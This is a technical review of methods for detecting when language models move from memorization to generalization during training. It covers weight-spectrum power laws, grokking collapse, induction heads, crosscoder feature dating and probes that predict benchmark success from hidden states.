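### The power-law exponent of a weight matrix

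The second approach ignores the loss entirely. For a layer with a weight matrix W of N rows and M columns, a researcher calculates the eigenvalues of

X = (1/N) × WᵀW

In a matrix of independent random numbers, nearly all the eigenvalues lie within a range known from random matrix theory. Training usually produces some much larger ones. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization holds that these large eigenvalues record the correlations a layer has learned, and that their density roughly follows a power law:

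density of eigenvalues at x ∝ x^(−α)

A lower α means a heavier tail. At α = 4, an eigenvalue in the tail has a one-in-eight chance of being more than twice the tail's starting value, and at α = 2 the chance is one in two. According to the theory, a layer with α above 5 or 6 is still close to random, a well-trained layer lies between 2 and 6, and 2 is ideal. A value below 2 indicates overfitting.

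This α differs from the decay exponent for hidden states, which describes how eigenvalues fall with their rank. The two move in opposite directions, with the decay exponent falling from 1 to 1/2 as α rises from 2 to 3.

To fit the exponent, one chooses a starting value x_min and uses the k eigenvalues at or above it:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(eigenvalue / x_min)

The estimate of α depends heavily on x_min. If the largest eigenvalues are 2, 3, 4, 8 and 20, starting the fit at 2 gives an α of 2.0, starting at 4 gives 2.3, and starting at 8 gives 3.2. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, which makes the fit more stable, but the tail may still contain only a few of them. WeightWatcher, Martin's open-source program, tries many starting values and keeps the one that gives the smallest maximum gap between the cumulative curves of the fitted and observed distributions.

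### Generalization that collapses

The most relevant test of these spectra followed grokking for much longer than usual. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that a network without weight decay could generalize late and then lose much of that ability. The extended version, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), describes two experiments. In one, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 training images over ten million steps, and in the other, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113.

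They also counted what they call correlation traps. For each layer, they shuffled the entries of the weight matrix at random, which destroys any correlations, and looked for eigenvalues far above the largest one expected from random matrix theory. Both networks had perfect training accuracy in all three phases:

| Network and phase | Test accuracy | Average α | Traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
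| Digits, before generalizing | low | 4.0 | 0 |
| Digits, at the peak | highest | 2.9 | 0 |
| Digits, after the collapse | about 50% | 1.1 | about 4 |
| Addition, before generalizing | 40% | 4.1 | 0 |
| Addition, generalizing | 97% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Addition, after the collapse | 68% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The networks kept much of what they had learned after the collapse, although Prakash and Martin describe it as a return to chance, which would be 10% for digits and below 1% for addition. The collapse is still a useful warning for anyone trying to date a single transition, because a network can pass from memorizing to generalizing and part of the way back while its training accuracy never changes.

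The exponent α fell in both experiments as the network began to generalize, which is encouraging because measuring it requires no data. After the collapse, though, α fell in the digit network and rose in the addition network, where it ended close to its value before generalization. An average α of 4 in the addition network could therefore mean either that the network had not yet generalized or that it had already stopped generalizing. The theoretical ideal of 2 also matched peak accuracy only for addition. In the digit network, the average was 2.9 at peak accuracy and later fell past 2. Prakash and Martin sometimes call α an early warning of the collapse, but elsewhere they report that it dipped below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped. They now treat it as the weaker of their two signals, and they consider its values in the collapsed addition network unreliable because the spectrum no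 longer looked like a clean power law.

Traps separated the collapsed networks from the others in both experiments. But they can't be used to detect the original shift from memorization to generalization, since there were none before or after it. The number of traps also doesn't reliably show how severe a collapse is. When the researchers added a little weight decay to the digit network, accuracy declined only slightly, yet the first layer developed two traps and the second developed one, just as the second layer had in the full collapse. Traps may be little more than a sign of oversized weights, because shuffling removes every pattern in a matrix except the sizes of its entries. Prakash and Martin prove that one large enough entry can create a trap, and they found a weight of about −14.8 in the collapsed digit network, far outside the earlier range. Tracking the largest weight in each layer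 might work just as well.

The addition network, like Nanda and colleagues' network, represented numbers as waves. Going by the published figures, its three main frequencies accounted for 28% of the variation in the number embeddings before generalization, 89% at the peak and 12% after the collapse. The same three frequencies still dominated the output, so the network hadn't replaced its method, but its representation of the numbers had become much noisier. Since it still answered every training pair correctly, it was probably relying again on something specific to those pairs.

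Language models probably would not collapse in this way during pretraining. The digit network trained on 1,000 images in batches of 200, so it made two million passes over the data in ten million steps, while OLMoE made 1.3 passes over its data. The digit network also began with weights eight times their usual size, which makes grokking more pronounced. Weight decay largely prevented the collapse.

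Prakash and Martin extend the argument to language models. They found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have an unusually large number of layers with α below 2, and suggest that this could harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they don't support this with measurements of memorization or failure. It is at least as likely that the threshold doesn't carry over to models of this kind. They acknowledge that α near 2 does not guarantee good generalization and that some very well-trained models have layers with much higher values.

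### Selecting language models without data

Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, ran a broader test in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022). They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the training data from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs, as well as the learning rate and the model's width or depth. They judged the translations by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. For each run, they calculated the rank correlation between BLEU and each of 28 generalization metrics over the course of training.

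Measures of the shape of the weight spectrum followed translation quality best. However, the plain power law was not the best of them. The highest median correlation came from fitting an exponential curve to the eigenvalues, and the second highest from a power law with an exponential cut-off:

density at x ∝ x^(−β) × e^(−λx)

Here β and λ are fitted constants, unrelated to the β and λ of the LLC. Yang and colleagues explain that several kinds of distribution look like straight lines on the usual logarithmic plots, and that it is often hard to tell which fits best. Many of their spectra had no straight section, typically when the fitted α was above 4, and they advise against using α for those spectra. The average α before generalization was about 4 in both of Prakash and Martin's networks, so the fit is least trustworthy in the part of the curve that matters most for detecting the shift.

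Unlike measures of spectral shape, measures of weight size tended to follow the gap between training and test performance, and they often ranked models in the wrong order of quality. A model can have a small gap and still be poor. For example, a translation model that scores 25 on its training data and 24 on new text has a smaller gap than one that scores 40 and 30, but it translates worse. If we treat the gap as a sign of memorization, then weight size was the better signal of memorization and spectral shape was the better signal of quality, so a developer might need both.

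The most informative runs are those without dropout, a technique that limits overfitting by randomly switching off neurons during training. Yang and colleagues report that the cut-off constant λ tracked BLEU in these overfitting runs as well as in runs with dropout. A measure that only rose or fell steadily during training could not track BLEU if BLEU peaked and then declined. This is some evidence that the spectrum contains information that the step count doesn't, at least in models trained repeatedly on a limited set of sentences.

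Comparisons between models were less reliable. When Yang and colleagues included runs with very high learning rates, the overall correlation had the opposite sign to the correlation within each group. They attribute such reversals to poor tuning and say that the theory applies to well-trained models. This limit is reasonable for a scientific theory, but it makes monitoring harder because developers often don't know during a run how well tuned it is.

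### Cost, settings and what remains to test

The two approaches differ greatly in how much compute they need. Estimating the LLC for all the checkpoints of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model took about 200 hours on an A100 processor. With 20 chains of 200 steps, 100 sequences per step and up to 1,024 tokens per sequence, each checkpoint requires gradients on as many as 410 million tokens. Li and colleagues measured RankMe on less than a fiftieth as much text and didn't need gradients. Later LLC runs used fewer chains, which cut the time to about two hours each on Google's TPU processors. But for a large model, estimating the LLC would still take far more compute than scoring the correct answers to a benchmark by their log-probability.

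Weight spectra take very little compute by comparison. A model with 7 billion parameters contains the equivalent of about 400 square matrices of width 4,096, and finding all their eigenvalues takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on 10,000 tokens.

The LLC and the spectral exponent both depend on settings that a developer has to choose without knowing the right answer. For the LLC, these are the sampler's step size, β and γ. Values that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. Since the scale of the estimates changes with the settings, only changes within a run are likely to be informative. The spectral exponent has fewer settings and a fixed reference value of 2, but its accuracy depends on whether the spectrum has a power-law tail.

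None of these studies compared either signal with a direct measure of memorization in a language model, so it is still uncertain whether either can separate memorizing from generalizing in such a model. A useful control would be a network trained on random labels, which can only memorize. If its α also fell towards 2, the fall would indicate fitting the data rather than generalization. For real language models, the spectra take little enough compute to calculate for all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run, and Eichin and colleagues have already identified when those models memorize particular passages and learn basic grammar.

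## Tracking circuits and features as they form

Effective rank and the LLC each reduce a layer or a whole network to one number. A more direct approach is to choose a mechanism with a known function and look for it in each checkpoint, as Nanda and colleagues did with the wave-based addition circuit. The best-studied mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. When induction heads form, that is good evidence of one narrow kind of generalization, but they form too early in pretraining to show when most of the abilities developers care about emerge. Newer methods follow thousands of learned features at once, but they take much more compute and are usually applied only after the run has finished.

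### How an induction head works

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights.

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once in a story, the model has just read "Mrs" again, and each word is one token. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded in the hidden state of "Dursley" that the previous token was "Mrs". The induction head relies on this record to match the current "Mrs", attends mostly to "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

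Induction heads predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. This rule applies to any pair of tokens, but it can mislead the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) found that as these heads formed, a model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" of a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

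To find induction heads, researchers run the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. With 50 tokens r₁ to r₅₀,

prefix-matching score = (1/50) × Σ (attention from the second rᵢ to the token that followed the first rᵢ)

A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Memorized phrases can't raise the score because the tokens are random. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

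### The coincidence with in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning (how much a model benefits from earlier text) as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

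The coincidence could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. The larger models also had only about 15 checkpoints each, too few to show that two changes happened together. Two experiments make the causal case stronger. In the first, the researchers changed what each head matches against at token j:

key = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In the second experiment, removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. There was no such test for the largest models.

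*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an experiment that forced one second-layer head in a small transformer to use an induction-like attention pattern during training. With a strong pattern, learning followed an exponential curve instead of the usual sudden change. With a weaker one, learning was slower, and at zero strength the sudden change returned. So at least part of the delay before the sudden change is the time the attention pattern takes to form.

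### Which heads support few-shot learning

Few-shot learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt, is different from having a lower loss late in a document. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples, such as words followed by their opposites. They then inserted that output while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

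They removed heads of each kind from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads clearly lowered few-shot accuracy, even when they spared the strongest induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two studies measured different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to.

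The estimated date at which in-context learning emerges depends greatly on which mechanism is tracked. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in models that gain layers during training. Yet few-shot accuracy in Pythia began to rise with the induction heads, long before the function-vector heads appeared. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads support the first improvement and help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Removing each kind of head at early checkpoints would be a good test of this.

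A developer also can't rely on following one head. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten checkpoints per model. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was more than 50 times its attention to a typical other token. Of the heads that qualified either when the circuit first appeared or at the end, only about a third qualified at both points. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end.

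Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, which is within roughly the first 2% of each run. The 20-billion-token checkpoint is the earliest public one for OLMoE and the first in Li, Fan and Zhou's experiment. All the improvements in mathematics that they dated came later, so induction head formation could not have marked any of them.

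Xu also found that the effective rank of a head's output on the test sequences rose at or before the point where the attention ratio passed 50, so it may be an earlier sign. In one Pythia head, the rank had jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens. The ratio was still below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and had passed 50 by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, but it could be as small as twofold, because the ratio may have passed 50 soon after 1.1 billion tokens. The rank also rises in heads with other functions, so it is useful only together with the attention test.

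A model can show a clear attention pattern and still give the wrong answer. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the three finished models completed a pair of random tokens correctly only 1.0% to 4.8% of the time. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads lowered this to 0.3% or less, which supports the two-head account. But in OLMoE, removing comparable random heads also lowered accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%, so the evidence there is much weaker.

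### Syntactic attention in BERT

Attention can also follow grammar. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", which is the object of "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how heads learn such links in BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They used the best head for each type of grammatical relation and scored how often the resulting links attached a word to the right partner. To date a change in this score or in accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test, they looked for the step t that maximizes

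[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. If three evenly spaced checkpoints score 50, 51 and 60, the value at the middle one is 9 − 1 = 8.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy turned upward later in it. To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

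new loss = usual loss + λ × Σ (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks that require fine-tuning.

| Syntactic attention | Usual loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
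| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention spike nor the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy appeared. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because it tests whether the pattern matters while the model is learning. However, Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they call the pattern necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over chance, which is 50% on BLiMP. The penalty used to suppress the pattern also worsened the loss and the GLUE score, so some of the grammatical deficit may come from general damage to the model.

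The timing of the spike is more useful for monitoring than its height, because promoting syntactic attention did not improve BLiMP accuracy and the attention score did not correlate with ability across random seeds. The order of events doesn't fit a simple shift from memorization to generalization. Intrinsic dimension fell for most of training but rose between the attention spike and the improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues call this interval a memorization phase, based on measures of complexity rather than a test of recall.

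### Dating features with a shared dictionary

Researchers knew about induction and syntactic attention before they looked for them in checkpoints. Sparse autoencoders can reveal features that nobody has named in advance. A feature here is a direction in the hidden states that becomes active for a recognizable kind of input, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. However, if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, the entries in one dictionary don't correspond to the entries in another.

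A crosscoder gives all the checkpoints a common list of features. It reads the hidden states for a token at every checkpoint, works out one activation per feature, and reconstructs each checkpoint's hidden state separately:

hidden state at checkpoint t ≈ constant(t) + Σ (activation of feature i) × (direction of feature i at t)

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activations multiplied by the lengths of their directions. If a feature doesn't help at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there to almost zero, so the lengths across checkpoints show when the feature formed. For example, if the direction for plural nouns had length 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 5,000, we would say that the feature formed between steps 512 and 5,000.

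Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. To check the dating method, they trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the feature's direction was longer (average correlation −0.87).

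Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is expected if induction features depend on previous-token features. But Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in the Pythia models at about step 1,000. Even a mechanism as simple as induction therefore has no single formation date, since attention scores and dictionary features detect different parts of it.

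### From word statistics to features

Ge and colleagues describe two stages of pretraining, which they call statistical learning and feature learning. In the first, the model's predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss neared the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies. In the second, features formed as the loss fell further. These findings agree with what Michaelov and colleagues found by comparing predictions with n-grams.

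They also measured how much of the available space the features used. For feature i,

dimensionality = (length of direction i)² / Σⱼ (component of direction j along direction i)²

Two features of equal length have a dimensionality of 1 each if they are at right angles and 1/2 each if they point the same way. Total dimensionality fell and then rose around the time new features appeared. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the old features were squeezed together to make room.

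This is probably the closest any of these methods comes to dating the shift developers have in mind, but the date is not very useful. Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through the run, and Pythia's learning rate peaks soon afterwards, so the training schedule may influence the timing. In the same family of models, accuracy on trivia questions mostly improved much later. A new feature also doesn't necessarily indicate generalization, since a model could use one to recall a memorized name. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

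The paper also reports that the directions of most features before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their later directions, and it presents this as a universal turning point. The result is less dramatic than it sounds. If a feature doesn't exist yet, its vector has almost no length and points in an arbitrary direction, so one would expect a right angle anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of the opposite error, in which a dictionary reports a feature as new when its direction has only rotated between two models. Apparent new features therefore need a separate test.

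### Do the features affect the answers?

Ge and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, as in "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must match "teachers", not "desk". They estimated how much each of 98,304 features contributed to the correct verb in the smaller model. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those restored it. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three features were each the largest contributor at different times, so the model kept the ability while the features behind it changed.

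Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used such effects to compare checkpoints. They estimated how much setting a feature to zero would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one, then calculated

relative effect at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / (sum of |effects| at all the compared checkpoints)

In Pythia 1B, a detector for the word ending "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For a feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", the effects were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. This suggests a shift from word endings to more general categories, as one would expect if the model were learning a rule. But Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints partly by looking for jumps in benchmark accuracy, so their method can help explain an improvement they already knew about but doesn't independently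 show when one occurred.

Chen and colleagues intervened during training, but neither of these studies did. Removing features from a checkpoint shows that the checkpoint uses them, not that their formation caused the model to improve.

A more recent proposal measures whether training is acting on a concept before the model has fully learned it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, first trained a probe to read a concept, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. The probe's weights define a set of directions. They then calculated how the loss would respond to small changes in the hidden states, and what share of that sensitivity lay along those directions:

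engagement = log₂ (share along the concept's directions / share expected for random directions)

In Pythia 1B, which has a width of 2,048, a concept with 16 directions would get a 0.8% share by chance. A share of 3.1% would give an engagement of 2. The Concept Energy is this engagement minus the engagement of a probe trained on random labels.

Across 19 checkpoints, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 of the 12 in the one-billion-parameter model. This peak also came before an improvement in grammatical behaviour. The results are encouraging, but the comparison favours an early signal because it uses the first peak even if a later one is higher. As with pathway distance, a peak is clear only in hindsight. For concepts such as part of speech, most peaks came between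 steps 64 and 1,000, again in the first 1% of the run.

### Cost and coverage

The prefix-matching score takes little compute and needs only the current checkpoint. Yin and Steinhardt computed it on 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens each, about 1/77 of the text that Li and colleagues ran through each checkpoint to measure RankMe.

Crosscoders need far more compute. The largest one that Ge and colleagues trained on the smaller Pythia has 98,304 features, a width of 768, and separate weights for reading and reconstructing each of 32 checkpoints. That comes to about 4.8 billion parameters for a single layer, 30 times as many as in the whole model. Training it on 800 million tokens also required hidden states from every checkpoint, which meant processing about 26 billion tokens in total. Adding a checkpoint would mean adding weights and training again, so the method is awkward to use during a run.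 A dictionary for the final checkpoint alone is smaller, but in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), one trained on the final output weights of Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints.

Finding a circuit can be harder than tracking it. Parley knew which hidden variables to probe for because the grammar was artificial, but in ordinary text those variables aren't known in advance. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes circuit discovery as labour-intensive. It also cites work on circuits that store individual facts, which form roughly at first and become more efficient later. A circuit can therefore form and mature while only recalling facts.

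Each successful case covers a narrow ability: copying a sequence, choosing a verb form, or following a pattern in a prompt. To use this approach to find when a model becomes good at programming or law, a developer would first have to identify the mechanisms behind those skills, and would probably need benchmark results to confirm that they had found the right ones.

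## Probes that predict benchmark results from hidden states

Nobody has identified the circuits behind most skills that developers care about, but it may be possible to predict a model's success without them. Liu and colleagues run a benchmark on one checkpoint and train a small network, called a probe, to predict the result for each question from the model's hidden states. They then apply the probe to later checkpoints instead of generating answers. Their best probe identifies fairly well which questions a checkpoint will answer correctly, and it continues to do so for the rest of the run. There is much less evidence that it can measure how much one checkpoint has improved on another, which a developer would need to tell when a change happened.

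### How the probe works

The procedure begins with ordinary benchmarking. One checkpoint answers each training question eight times, and the share of correct answers is its success rate on that question. Liu and colleagues train the probe to predict this rate from the hidden states that the model computes while processing the question, before it writes any of its answer. At a later checkpoint, they run n new questions through the model once and average the probe's predictions:

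predicted score = (1/n) × Σ probe(hidden states for question i)

They used MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and BBH (many kinds of reasoning puzzles). They judged the probes mainly by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model solves than to a random question it fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A question counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts.

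The table shows the average AUROC over the six benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model at step 800,000:

| Method | How it makes a prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Submodel probe | A small non-linear network combines hidden states from all 32 layers | 0.789 |
| LoRA probe | Small matrices added to the checkpoint's own weights adapt it to predict success | 0.676 |
| Linear probe | A separate linear formula for each layer, averaged over the layers | 0.581 |
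| Loss baseline | A linear formula based on the model's loss on the question | 0.580 |

The submodel is clearly the best of the four. Its mean squared error of 0.105 means its prediction for a single question is typically off by about 32 percentage points, but many of these errors cancel when averaged over a benchmark.

The loss baseline is weak because the loss on a question mostly measures how predictable its wording is. The log-probability of the correct answer would be a stronger baseline.

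Liu and colleagues conclude from the poor linear result that the relationship between hidden states and success is highly non-linear. That may be too strong, because some of their linear probe's weakness may come from averaging over every layer, including uninformative ones. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on just one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when the model should reason for longer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the multiple-choice parts of BBH. Fine-tuning the model to make its hidden states more predictive accounted for at most 0.04 of that.

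### Transfer to later checkpoints

A probe is useful for monitoring only if it still works after the model has changed. The submodel probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 did only slightly better on the last checkpoint, at 0.778. The LoRA probe from step 200,000 fell from 0.674 to 0.568, probably because its added matrices were fitted to weights that later training changed.

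Two other models showed similar results to the submodel. On the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at step 656,000, a probe trained on the checkpoint from step 100,000 scored 0.747, and one trained on the checkpoint from step 600,000 scored 0.757. On Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, a probe trained on the checkpoint from step 400,000 scored 0.781 on that checkpoint and 0.743 on the final one, at step 2,627,000.

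Liu and colleagues interpret this stability as an "invariant property of the model architecture". However, each probe was trained and tested within one run, where later hidden states develop from earlier ones. To show that the architecture is responsible, they would have to test a probe from one run on another that started from different random weights.

The Apertus results also show that a probe can keep ranking questions well while its predicted success rates become less accurate. The mean squared error of the probe from step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the final checkpoint. A probe trained on that final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so some of the rise came from the age of the probe. If the remaining difference came entirely from predictions that were uniformly too high or too low, the predicted benchmark score would be off by

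√(0.138 − 0.109) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points. The errors could instead be scattered in both directions and mostly cancel, but AUROC can't distinguish between these cases.

### When the set-up cost is repaid

Each later checkpoint takes very little time to evaluate, but the first one takes a lot, because the model has to answer thousands of training questions:

| Model | Set-up time | Speedup at each later checkpoint | Checkpoints needed to save time overall |
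|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | 8.4 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38.1 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 114.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

For the base model, training the probe took 2.5 hours of the set-up time, and collecting answers took the rest. At 0.78 hours for a full evaluation and 0.05 for the probe, the number of checkpoints needed to break even is

8.4 / (0.78 − 0.05) ≈ 11.5

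Liu and colleagues' transfer table for this model covers eight checkpoints. Benchmarking all eight directly would have taken about 6.2 hours, less time than setting up the probe. Over 154 checkpoints, the probe would take about 16 hours instead of 120, making it 7.5 times faster overall. A developer who retrained the probe every dozen checkpoints to keep its predictions accurate would save almost no time.

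The probe compares less favourably with question subsets once these times are included. Over 50 checkpoints, the base model's probe takes 8.4 + 50 × 0.05 = 10.9 hours and the full benchmarks take 39. In the time the probe takes, a developer could therefore test each checkpoint on 28% of the questions, far more than the 2% subset that the probe beat on MMLU. On MMLU, 28% would be about 3,900 questions, and the average sampling error would be roughly half a percentage point, compared with an error of 1.6 points for the probe.

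HumanEval is different because it had only 64 test problems. A 28% subset would contain 18 of them and typically miss the full score by about 8 points, while the probe missed it by 2.6. But a benchmark this small is quick to run in full. The probe makes the most sense for models that write long answers to a small number of questions.

Training a probe on less data reduces the set-up work but can make the probe less accurate. When Liu and colleagues trained probes on 20% subsets, the AUROC stayed about the same on MMLU but fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on BBH and from 0.78 to 0.63 on MBPP. They call the decline slight, although the MBPP probe lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

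### Ranking questions and comparing checkpoints

A probe can show when a model improved only if its average prediction rises as the model gets better. AUROC doesn't test this. Suppose a probe has learned only how hard questions are, and it scores the four questions in a benchmark 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at every checkpoint. An early checkpoint solves only the first question, and a later one solves the first three. The AUROC is 1 at both checkpoints, but the predicted benchmark score stays at 50% while the actual score rises from 25% to 75%.

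The loss baseline, by contrast, ranked questions poorly within a checkpoint, but Du and colleagues found that a checkpoint's average pretraining loss correlated closely with its benchmark scores. So a measure can fail Liu and colleagues' test and still be good at comparing checkpoints.

Recognizing the type of question may be enough for a high AUROC. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of puzzles that a model solves 80% of the time and half of puzzles that it solves 20% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes between the two types ranks a solved question above a failed one in 64% of pairs and gives both the same score in 32%. Counting ties as half,

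AUROC = 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80

This is the submodel's result on BBH. Liu and colleagues put questions from each of the benchmark's subtasks in both the training and test sets, so their probe could learn the model's success rate on each subtask. For Olmo 3 Think, the probe's AUROC on BBH was between 0.92 and 0.96 before the model had written any of its reasoning. Differences between subtasks could help explain these high scores if the model nearly always solved some subtasks and often failed others.

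Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe this as a general problem with predicting whether a model will answer correctly. A predictor can exploit the fact that a model is weaker in history than in science, or that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. They propose a subtraction:

contribution of information about the model ≈ performance using the hidden states − performance using only information about the question

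Alkiek and colleagues report results that allow a rough comparison between a hidden-state probe and a classifier that saw only the text of each question. On BBH, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 and the probe had 0.81. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the figures were 0.53 and 0.63. The text alone therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing on BBH but only about a quarter on MedQA. The hidden states seem to add some information about what the model knows, though a better text classifier might reduce the difference.

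*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this with models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions after controlling for question difficulty. They could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty alone can't do. But Liu and colleagues' probe makes its prediction before the model starts to answer, so it can't use information that appears only during the reasoning.

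On MMLU, the probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.661 on its own checkpoint but 0.698 when transferred to the last one. This is easier to explain if the probe relies mainly on question difficulty, because a probe that had mainly learned what the model knew at step 200,000 would probably do best at that step. Lucky guesses could also explain the difference, since they make an early model's results harder to predict.

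A better test would compare models directly. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one can predict which of two pretrained models will do better after fine-tuning. A probe could be tested the same way on pairs of checkpoints. Alkiek and colleagues' results suggest that this may be difficult. Their probes predicted correctness reasonably well for each of four model sizes, but the probabilities were not comparable between sizes. On MedQA, choosing the answer with the highest predicted probability gave an accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 88.4% for always using the largest model and 95.3% for always choosing a correct answer when there was one. However, they trained a separate probe for each size, while Liu and colleagues use the same probe throughout a run.

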